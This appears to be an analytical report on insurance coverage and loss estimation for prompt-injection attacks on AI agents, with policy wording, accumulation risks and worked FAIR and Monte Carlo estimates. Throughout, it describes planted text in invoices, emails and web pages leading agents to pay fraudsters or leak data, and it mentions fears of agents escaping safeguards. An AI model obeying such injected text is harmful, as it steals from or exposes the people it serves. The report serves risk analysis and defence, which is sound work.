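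Under silent cover, where a policy neither includes nor excludes a risk, the insurer has charged nothing for that risk and the customer can't be sure of getting paid. After NotPetya, Merck spent years in court against property insurers who argued that an exclusion for acts of war applied, and Lloyd's of London required its insurers to state clearly whether their property policies covered cyberattacks.

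Trout and colleagues also suspect that insurers underestimate the risk. They cite a survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters considered their customers' management of AI risk adequate, and another in which only one in five businesses had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The comparison is weak evidence at best, because the two surveys covered different groups and used different questions.

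Some insurers are now excluding AI-related claims from their coverage. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy wording that many US insurers use. In January 2026 it introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in commercial general liability policies. Form CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. Form CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury.

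These forms would not affect the joinery's $5,000 loss, because general liability insurance covers harm to other people, not money stolen from the policyholder. They would matter if planted text made an agent turn off a customer's heating in winter and the pipes burst, or made it publish a false accusation. Agents built on language models are a form of generative AI, so an insurer could probably use the exclusion to deny both claims. Exclusions that individual insurers have added to other kinds of policy, such as professional liability, could affect many more injection claims.

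### Which policy would pay for an injected agent?

The joinery could plausibly claim under a cyber or crime policy, but neither fits well. Cyber policies often depend on whether someone gained unauthorised access to a computer system. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives prompt injection as a case where that wording is open to dispute. The attacker sent an email to an address that accepts mail from anyone, and the assistant then used access it already had. The joinery could argue that controlling the assistant amounts to controlling the system, and the insurer could answer that the system worked as configured.

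A crime policy is a more natural fit for stolen money, but its wording can make claims just as difficult. "Social engineering" cover typically applies when a fraudster deceives an employee, and an AI assistant is not an employee. Computer fraud cover typically requires that the use of a computer directly caused the transfer.

US appeals courts have disagreed about how direct that connection must be. Criminals posing as a supplier persuaded staff at the oil company Apache to change the supplier's bank details. Apache lost its case in 2016 because the court considered the fraudulent email incidental to the payment. In 2018, the software company Medidata won a similar case because the thieves had used code that made its email system display a false sender. The visible part of the joinery's invoice resembles the Apache fraud, but the hidden text works on software, as in the Medidata case. A business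 might therefore find it easier to claim for an injection as computer fraud than for a trick played on a human clerk.

Which policy the $5,000 loss falls under can depend on whose money it was. Professional liability insurance covers claims by clients, so it wouldn't replace the joinery's own money. But if an accounting firm's assistant paid the same invoice from a client's account, the client could sue the firm, and this would be the obvious policy for the firm to claim on.

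The claim may not be worth making in any case. The insurer would pay at most half the loss if the joinery's policy has a $2,500 deductible, and nothing if the deductible is $5,000. Many small thefts spread across businesses could therefore cost them large sums in total while hardly appearing in insurers' records.

### Policies that name AI

Leung and colleagues compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, relying mainly on what insurers have published about them. Fourteen of the 26 explicitly cover AI. Munich Re emphasizes models whose performance declines over time, Armilla emphasizes false output and AI liability more broadly, and Coalition emphasizes deepfakes. None of these products is marketed mainly as cover for theft through an injected agent, although broad wording such as "AI agent failure" might include it.

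The comparison relies on what insurers advertise, so it doesn't show what they would pay. Leung and colleagues counted a threat as covered if a product page named it, without seeing the contract, and they acknowledge that checking the contracts would have reduced the number of covered threats. A firm that wants protection against prompt injection should therefore look for a clause covering payments made by its own agents.

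Pricing such policies is also difficult. Trout and colleagues argue that claims records go out of date too quickly, because the length of tasks that agents can complete doubles roughly every four months. They propose using test results to help set prices. But attack success rates for the same Claude model varied 25-fold between tests, so an insurer's choice of test could affect the price more than the customer's safeguards do.

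### Where many claims could come from at once

Trout and colleagues list six sources of accumulation risk (many claims from one cause) for AI agents in general. The last column of the table applies each of them to prompt injection.

| Source | Why losses could coincide | Relevance to prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in the law | One ruling can raise liability for many firms | A court could decide that injected payments are unauthorised, which would affect every US bank |
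| Cloud companies | Three companies provide about 60% of the cloud services agents run on | Low; the main danger is an outage |
| Popular applications and tools | One bug reaches all of a product's users | High; the Agentforce flaw is an example |
| Model developers | Three companies account for over 80% of deployments | High if an update weakens a model's resistance |
| Weaknesses common to the technology | One method works on many models | High; includes self-spreading injections |
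| Interactions between agents | Errors can reinforce one another | Moderate; planted text could start the process |

Trout and colleagues describe the 80% figure for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as a share of deployments in one place and a share of the market in another, which need not be the same. Neither measures the share of agents that can move money, which would be more useful for estimating theft.

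The danger is lower because each model developer offers several families of models with different weaknesses, and because most application developers keep a backup model from another supplier. A backup helps in an outage because everyone notices that the main model has stopped working. It gives much less protection against prompt injection, since a firm has no reason to switch models while its agent appears to be working normally.

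Attacks on weaknesses common to the whole technology, including self-spreading injections, had not caused a major loss when Trout and colleagues wrote in July 2026. They found only demonstrations, none of which had persisted. They also think the speed of AI development helps, because companies replace much of the software every few months and old flaws have less time to accumulate. But replacing software can also introduce new flaws, as happened when Bankr rewrote its bot and left out a safeguard.

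Insurers currently limit their exposure with low maximum payouts, in the tens of millions of dollars, and with exclusions for large failures at model developers. An insurer enforcing such an exclusion would need logs to determine whether the model or the customer's own settings caused the loss. A prompt-injection loss could easily have both causes, since the model followed the injected text and the customer had let the agent make payments without approval.

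### The $100 billion scenario

Trout and colleagues also describe a worst case in which a disaster causes about $100 billion in direct damage and then reduces US economic output by several trillion dollars over five years. Most of the loss comes from the reaction, as insurers withdraw cover, businesses stop adopting AI, regulators clamp down and investors pull out. They cite as a precedent the period after the September 11 attacks in 2001, when insurers stopped covering terrorism, and construction projects and airlines came to a halt until governments stepped in.

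This is a scenario for AI catastrophes in general, not an estimate of losses from prompt injection. Trout and colleagues assume the $100 billion figure and attach no probability to it. Thieves would need 20 million payments of $5,000 to take that much, so an injection attack on this scale would have to destroy or disable something far more valuable than individual bank accounts. The trillions are lost output, as in the Lloyd's payments scenario, and can't be added to stolen money or repair bills.

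In their scenario, Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to absorb catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars, with some strain. They think governments would have to provide most of the cover for larger losses. The company behind the study has a commercial interest in presenting insurance as essential to the economy, although the many co-authors include people from rival insurers, universities and AI developers. Not all of them endorse every claim.

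### How new the risk is for insurers

CyberCube, which models cyber losses for insurers, thinks AI mostly speeds up kinds of cyber loss that insurers already know. Much of the evidence on prompt injection fits this view. The joinery's loss is invoice fraud, a leaked mailbox is a data breach, and the altered Cline package was a supply-chain attack. An insurer that accepted this view could keep its existing models and assume more frequent claims.

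Leung and colleagues partly agree. They regard many AI threats as familiar risks in a new form, and they think agents with the "lethal trifecta" need better safeguards before they need insurance. But they call many firms' dependence on a few models the clearest new problem for insurers. They quote Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who warns of "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". Kalinich also co-wrote *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, so the two papers do not support this concern entirely independently.

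Cyber insurers have for years modelled how the failure of a large cloud company would affect many clients at once, and the CrowdStrike outage showed the damage a single supplier's mistake can do. A weakness in an AI model can also cause theft, not just downtime, and insurers may find it hard to tell which losses share a cause. If 5,000 firms each lost $5,000 through the same weakness, their insurers could receive 5,000 fraud claims that seem unrelated. An insurer that traced its claims to the model's developer might be able to refuse payment under an exclusion for upstream failures. If every insurer did so, the firms would bear the full $25 million.

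## Putting a number on the risk: worked estimates

Security analysts often estimate losses with Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), which multiplies the frequency of loss events by their severity and uses ranges for uncertain values. The method works for prompt injection, but almost every input is still an assumption. For a hypothetical business with an expected loss of about $148,000 a year, a reasonable change to one assumption can lower the estimate to $15,000 or raise it to $1.5 million.

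### How the method works

The Open Group's *Standard for Risk Analysis (O-RA)* divides a risk analysis into five stages. The analyst first defines a single loss scenario by stating who attacks, what they attack and who bears the loss. The next two stages estimate how often the loss would occur and how severe it would be. The fourth combines these estimates, and the fifth repeats the calculation with extra safeguards to find out how much they would save.

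Each range should contain the true value nine times out of ten. People tend to make their ranges too narrow, so the standard includes a test. The analyst imagines choosing between a bet that pays $1,000 if the true value falls within the range and a wheel that pays $1,000 nine times out of ten. An analyst who would rather spin the wheel should widen the range.

A computer then simulates the year thousands of times, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. For each simulated year, it draws a value from every range, calculates the frequency of loss events, then draws the number of events and a cost for each. The resulting list of possible annual losses shows the average and how bad the worst years are.

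The Open Group warns that a result cannot be more precise than its inputs. The taxonomy behind the method also assumes that the inputs vary independently. This assumption is reasonable for unconnected attacks on one firm, but a common-cause attack needs a separate scenario.

### Published attempts for AI agents

The FAIR Institute's *Risk-Based Approach to Leveraging Agents* applies the method to an agent that scans 500 suppliers a day for security problems and emails them about what it finds. The article assumes that one scan in 200 leads to a damaging email, because of an injection or the model's own error, and that each such email costs $50,000 to $250,000, not counting wider harm to the brand. It estimates annual losses of $6 million to $12 million, or less than $50,000 if a person approves every email.

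The article mistakenly gives 2.5 damaging emails a week, when one in 200 of 500 daily scans is 2.5 a day. At the daily rate, even the lowest cost per email would bring the annual loss to about $46 million. The costs are also invented for illustration, so the example is useful for learning the steps but not as a benchmark.

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, price the risk of each task separately. They score an agent's recorded actions by features such as whether anyone can undo them, then combine the score with the value of the customer's assets and the terms of an insurance policy. They base their dollar amounts on 31 public cases because insurers have no settled claims for AI agents yet. They say their results are not "final actuarial rates". The prices also cover every kind of agent failure, not just injection.

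Their findings on human review are more useful here. In records of 1,000 real coding tasks, reviewing the 18.8% that would benefit most from a check reduced the average of the worst 5% of losses to about $3,100. When a panel of AI models chose which tasks to review, the same reduction required reviewing 51.3% of them. Both results depend on the same estimated costs.

*From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues, 2026) calculates a risk score by multiplying five factors, including frequency and severity, and dividing by the strength of the safeguards. That strength is the chance of a catastrophe without the safeguards divided by the chance with them. A warehouse robot scores 2,563,283. The scores are not amounts of money, and the researchers intend them only for comparing one system with another.

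*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses a related method to estimate the damage from criminals who use AI, rather than those who attack AI agents. It uses expert estimates of how a model's benchmark scores would change each input to the calculation, then runs a Monte Carlo simulation to get an expected annual loss. Estimates for prompt injection need a similar step to convert test results into rates for deployed agents.

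Trout and colleagues want to use test results to help set insurance prices. They would estimate the probability of failure from ordinary performance tests and the worst possible severity from deliberate attacks on the system. They note that public incident databases rarely if ever include exact costs. None of these attempts uses observed prompt-injection losses to estimate an annual loss.

### One business

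Suppose a company's agents read 5 million emails, documents, web pages and other outside items a year, or about 14,000 a day. Every value in the table is assumed.

| Input | Assumed value | Evidence that could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside items read per year | 5 million | The company's own logs |
| Share that are hostile | 1 in 100,000 | A search of the company's own mail, files and visited pages |
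| Share of hostile items that an agent obeys | 2% | Tests of the company's own agents with new attacks |
| Share of obeyed items that cause a loss | 10% | Tests that record the damage, and logs of blocked actions |
| Median cost of a loss event | $200,000 | Past losses, or insurance claims from similar firms |
| Spread of costs (σ) | 2 | The same records, including the largest losses |

Multiplying the first four inputs gives the frequency:

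5,000,000 × 1/100,000 × 2% × 10% = 0.1 loss events a year

The agents encounter 50 hostile items a year and obey one. One in ten obeyed items causes a loss, so the company should expect a loss about once a decade.

For severity, the estimate uses a lognormal distribution, in which most losses are modest and a few are enormous. The number σ sets how widely they vary. With σ = 2, about two-thirds of losses fall between $27,000 and $1.48 million. The mean is

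$200,000 × e^(σ²/2) = $200,000 × e² ≈ $1.48 million

which is more than seven times the median. The expected annual loss is 0.1 × $1.48 million, or about $148,000. One loss event in twenty costs more than $5.4 million, and those few events account for almost two-thirds of the expected loss.

The company will probably never have a year that costs $148,000. If loss events occur independently, about nine years in ten cost nothing, one in a hundred costs more than about $2.6 million, and one in 200 costs more than $5.4 million. Because the average annual loss depends so much on rare years, a short simulation estimates it unreliably. With 10,000 simulated years, the estimate could easily be off by a quarter, while a million would reduce the typical error to about 2%.

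Past cyber losses give some support for the value of σ. The Cyentia Institute's median and 95th-percentile losses imply a σ of almost exactly 2 for firms with less than $100 million in revenue and about 2.9 for firms with more than $10 billion.

But those figures describe publicly recorded cyber incidents, which include few small thefts. The assumed distribution puts only 3% of loss events below $5,000, the amount the joinery lost to its poisoned invoice. If 90% of injection losses were $5,000 thefts and the other 10% followed the distribution, the expected annual loss would be about $15,000. The expected loss therefore changes tenfold depending on whether injections mostly cause small frauds or full data breaches, and too few incidents have been reported to tell which is more common.

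### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their assumed values. The ranges are also assumptions, though evidence supports some of them. For example, 0.4% of attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in one test and 10% in another, and the median costs come from insurance claims and public loss records.

| Input | Range | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|
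| Hostile share | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000 | $15,000 to $1.5 million |
| Share obeyed | 0.4% to 10% | $30,000 to $740,000 |
| Share of obeyed items that cause a loss | 2.5% to 40% | $37,000 to $590,000 |
| Spread of costs (σ) | 1.5 to 2.5 | $62,000 to $455,000 |
| Median cost | $110,000 to $603,000 | $81,000 to $446,000 |
| Items read | 4 million to 6 million | $118,000 to $177,000 |

The hostile share matters most because it is the least known. The assumed rate is close to what web scans found, but those scans don't cover company mailboxes. A company with limited time should therefore search its own mail before refining its estimate of what a breach costs.

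Uncertainty also raises the average, so an analyst who multiplies six best guesses together will usually get an answer that is too low. If the company treats the first three ranges in the table as 90% ranges and lets all three inputs vary at once, the frequency could plausibly be anywhere from 0.004 to 2.3 loss events a year. The median is still 0.1, but the average is about 0.6, because the high values raise it far more than the low values reduce it. The expected annual loss rises to about $900,000.

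Better tests could narrow the third range. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) describes tests that record how much money an agent loses to a fraudster, because a pass-or-fail score doesn't distinguish a ¥50 loss from a ¥40,000 one. Such results could also help estimate severity, provided the test accounts resemble real ones.

Limiting what an agent can do reduces the severity of losses. If the company could keep every loss below $1 million, the average cost of a loss event would fall from $1.48 million to about $380,000, and the expected annual loss would fall to $38,000. The limit would change the outcome of only one loss event in five. Payment caps can limit losses from stolen money but not from leaked data.

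*Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026) examined 26 systems that trade options, which are contracts to buy or sell an asset at a set price. None verified their inputs, and 13 could place orders with no upper limit on the loss. A severity estimate based on past data breaches would be meaningless for those 13.

### One widespread event

Suppose attackers find a flaw in a popular agent product with 10,000 business customers and 10 million individual users. Planted text reaches the agents of 20% of each group, and 3% of those reached suffer a loss. Affected businesses lose an average of $1.48 million, as in the first estimate, and affected users lose $500 each. Each of the 10,000 businesses also spends $20,000 to find out whether attackers got in. These inputs are all assumed as well.

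| Cost | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Direct harm to businesses | 60 × $1.48 million | $89 million |
| Direct harm to users | 60,000 × $500 | $30 million |
| Checking by businesses | 10,000 × $20,000 | $200 million |
| Total | | $319 million |

Checking costs more in total than the direct harm, even though 9,940 of the 10,000 businesses lost nothing to the attackers. This holds as long as each check costs more than about $12,000. If the developer could prove from its logs which 8,000 businesses never received the planted text, those businesses could skip the check. The total loss would then fall by half, to about $159 million, and the savings would exceed the amount the attackers took.

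Figures from the developer's records could replace the assumed number of customers and the assumed 20% exposure. Investigations after an attack would show how many exposed customers suffered a loss, and banks' refund records would show how much users lost. Invoices from earlier emergencies would show what a check costs. Until an attack happens, the 3% is the hardest assumption to replace, because it depends on what each customer allows its agent to do.

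The direct harm to businesses could also differ greatly from $89 million, because one very large loss at a single company could double the total. With σ = 2, the standard deviation of the total for 60 businesses is about $84 million.

The $319 million is the cost if the event happens. If the chance of that is 2% each year, the expected loss is about $6.4 million a year, but there is no good evidence for choosing 2% over 0.2% or 10%.

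### The same harm as a diffuse wave

Many small attacks that exploit no shared flaw could cause the same direct harm. Six hundred businesses like the one in the first estimate, each averaging 0.1 loss events a year, would have 60 a year in total. If unconnected thieves also took $500 from each of 60,000 users of various products, the direct harm would again be about $119 million.

That amounts to five businesses a month and about 160 users a day. None of these attacks would appear on that year's list of major cyber events. Customers would not spend $200 million on checks, so the wave would appear to cost that much less than the single event, even though the victims would have lost just as much.

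Even a careful count of loss events could miss some of the losses from these attacks, because under The Open Group's standard a loss counts as a loss event only once someone observes it. If half of the users never noticed their missing $500, the count would leave out $15 million of their $30 million in losses.

A bank could detect a diffuse wave of attacks better by comparing groups of customers than by counting events. It could compare fraud losses on accounts that agents can use with losses on similar accounts that they can't. An extra loss of $3 a year per account would go unnoticed on any one statement, but across 10 million accounts the comparison would show the full $30 million. The bank would have to make sure that the two groups were otherwise similar, since people who give an agent access to their money may take other risks too.

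### What counts as a loss

The $319 million is the cost to the victims and to the businesses that checked their systems. An economist estimating the loss to society as a whole might count the users' $30 million differently, because the theft transferred it to the thieves. Most people, though, would not want to count a thief's gain as a benefit. The $200 million of checking is a loss either way, since it uses skilled work that could have produced something else. An estimate should make clear whether it gives the cost to victims and businesses or the loss to society.

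FAIR leaves this choice to the analyst's client. The Open Group explains that FAIR measures a loss from the point of view of the party that bears it. Each party's estimate can therefore be correct while their sum counts some losses twice. If banks refunded $20 million of the $30 million that users lost, adding the refunds to the users' original losses would give $50 million instead of $30 million.

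The same mistake can happen with insurance payments, fines and lost customers. An insurer's payment to a business is already included in the business's loss. A fine is a cost to the company but income for the government. If a customer leaves for a competitor, the competitor gains most of what the first company loses.

Some harms can't sensibly be given a dollar value. If an agent leaks private medical letters, the total should include response costs and legal claims, but these don't measure the patients' distress. A made-up price per letter would make the total look complete while hiding the most serious harm, so an estimate can report such harms as counts instead, for instance $2 million in costs and 4,000 people whose letters leaked. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* similarly scores leaked information separately from lost money.

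### Precautions and agents not used

Businesses also pay for prevention, even when no attack happens. Suppose staff at the company in the first estimate approve 200,000 agent actions a year. At one minute each and $30 an hour, that costs $100,000. The expected loss is $148,000, so approval pays for itself only if it prevents at least two-thirds of that loss. If the company could find the riskiest 18.8% of actions, the share of tasks that Xu and colleagues reviewed, checking only those would cost about $19,000 and would need to prevent only 13% of the loss to break even.

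A company that could not survive a $5.4 million loss may reasonably spend more than these averages justify. It could also decide not to use the agent. But if the agent saves $300,000 a year, giving it up costs the company $152,000 a year on average after subtracting the expected loss from injections, and a count of attacks would not include that cost.

*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) describes this choice in an economic model. In the model, a firm does best by deploying no AI when the damage from a breach is large enough compared with its readiness to use AI. The modeled firm cares only about average losses, so a more cautious firm would stop deploying AI at a lower level of damage.

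Some evidence suggests that companies are holding back. In a survey reported by the trade magazine 24x7, 98% of cybersecurity respondents said that security and data concerns had slowed their agent projects, reduced their scope or added review steps. The figure combines very different responses, since an extra review step may cost little while a cancelled project can cost a great deal. The survey also comes from Apono, which sells access-control software. In another survey, cited by Trout and colleagues, some 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their adoption of AI, but their stated concern was errors and malfunctions.

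News reports suggest a similar mix of motives. Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) and Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) both describe firms that restrict agents because they fear the agents will go rogue. These restrictions would also limit the damage from an injection, so only part of their cost should be attributed to prompt injection.

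The only large estimate of losses from forgone AI use is similarly broad, covering all AI risks. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, calculates that poor insurance cover for AI could cost the United States about $200 billion in output over a decade. That is about a tenth of the gain from AI that the International Monetary Fund forecasts. The company lowered a measure of the country's readiness for AI and assumed that the forecast gain would shrink in proportion. Nobody has published an estimate of how much of this loss comes from prompt injection.

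### The records a company needs

A company can replace most of the assumed inputs if it keeps the right records. Trout and colleagues list many of them as information that insurers will need. For prompt injection, the most useful are:

- the number of outside items that agents read, by source
- a copy of whatever an agent read before a suspicious action, since a planted web page may later change or disappear
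- every payment, deletion and outgoing message, with the model version that produced it
- actions that a filter or a person blocked, and the reason
- dated results of attack tests on the company's own agents
- for each loss event, the money lost and recovered, the hours of work and who paid

The hostile share takes the most effort to measure. At the assumed rate of 1 in 100,000, a sample of 10,000 emails would probably contain no hostile items. Finding about ten would mean searching a million items, so a company would need software to pick out suspicious text and people to check the matches. Companies could also pool their results.

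Many organisations lack basic records. In a survey by the security company Check Point, reported by TechInformed, 44% of organisations could not trace where sensitive data goes once it enters an AI workflow. Managers' answers are a poor substitute for such records. In a survey covered by ASIS International, 65% of senior executives said their organisation had tools or processes to respond to misuse that leads to data leaks and prompt injection, but only 35% of staff agreed.

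Companies should also record loss events separately from other incidents. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, 47% of respondents reported a security incident involving an AI agent in the past year. Such an incident may not involve prompt injection and may cause no loss. A company that used 0.47 as its yearly frequency of loss events would calculate an expected loss of almost $700,000 instead of $148,000.

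### Updating after a quiet year

A year without a loss event should lower the estimate, but usually not to zero. A standard way to update a frequency is to treat the starting estimate as if it came from earlier experience:

new frequency = (*a* + loss events observed) / (*b* + years observed)

Here the starting estimate is treated as equivalent to having seen *a* loss events in *b* years. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 10, the starting frequency is 0.1 loss events a year. A year without a loss event lowers the frequency to 1/11, or 0.091, and the expected annual loss from $148,000 to about $134,000. A year with one loss event would raise the frequency to 2/11 and the expected loss to about $269,000. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) suggests the same statistical model for forecasting what customers' use of AI will cost a software company.

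No company has ten years of experience with AI agents, so a weight of ten years is generous. A company that knows less at the start learns more from a year without loss events. With the three wide ranges used earlier, such a year makes the highest frequencies unlikely and lowers the average frequency from about 0.6 a year to about 0.16, which reduces the expected loss from about $900,000 to about $240,000.

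This works only if the company would have noticed a loss. If it detects half of its loss events, a year with no detected losses counts as only half a year of evidence. Earlier years also become weaker evidence when agents gain new permissions or attackers become more active. A company that gave its agents access to its bank account in December can learn little about the risk of theft from the absence of losses between January and November.

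We learn even less from a quiet year about the chance of a widespread event. If that chance is 2% a year, 98 years in 100 pass without one, compared with 90 in 100 if it is 10%. One quiet year is hardly enough to tell which chance is right, although the expected loss from the $319 million event is $6.4 million a year at 2% and $32 million at 10%.
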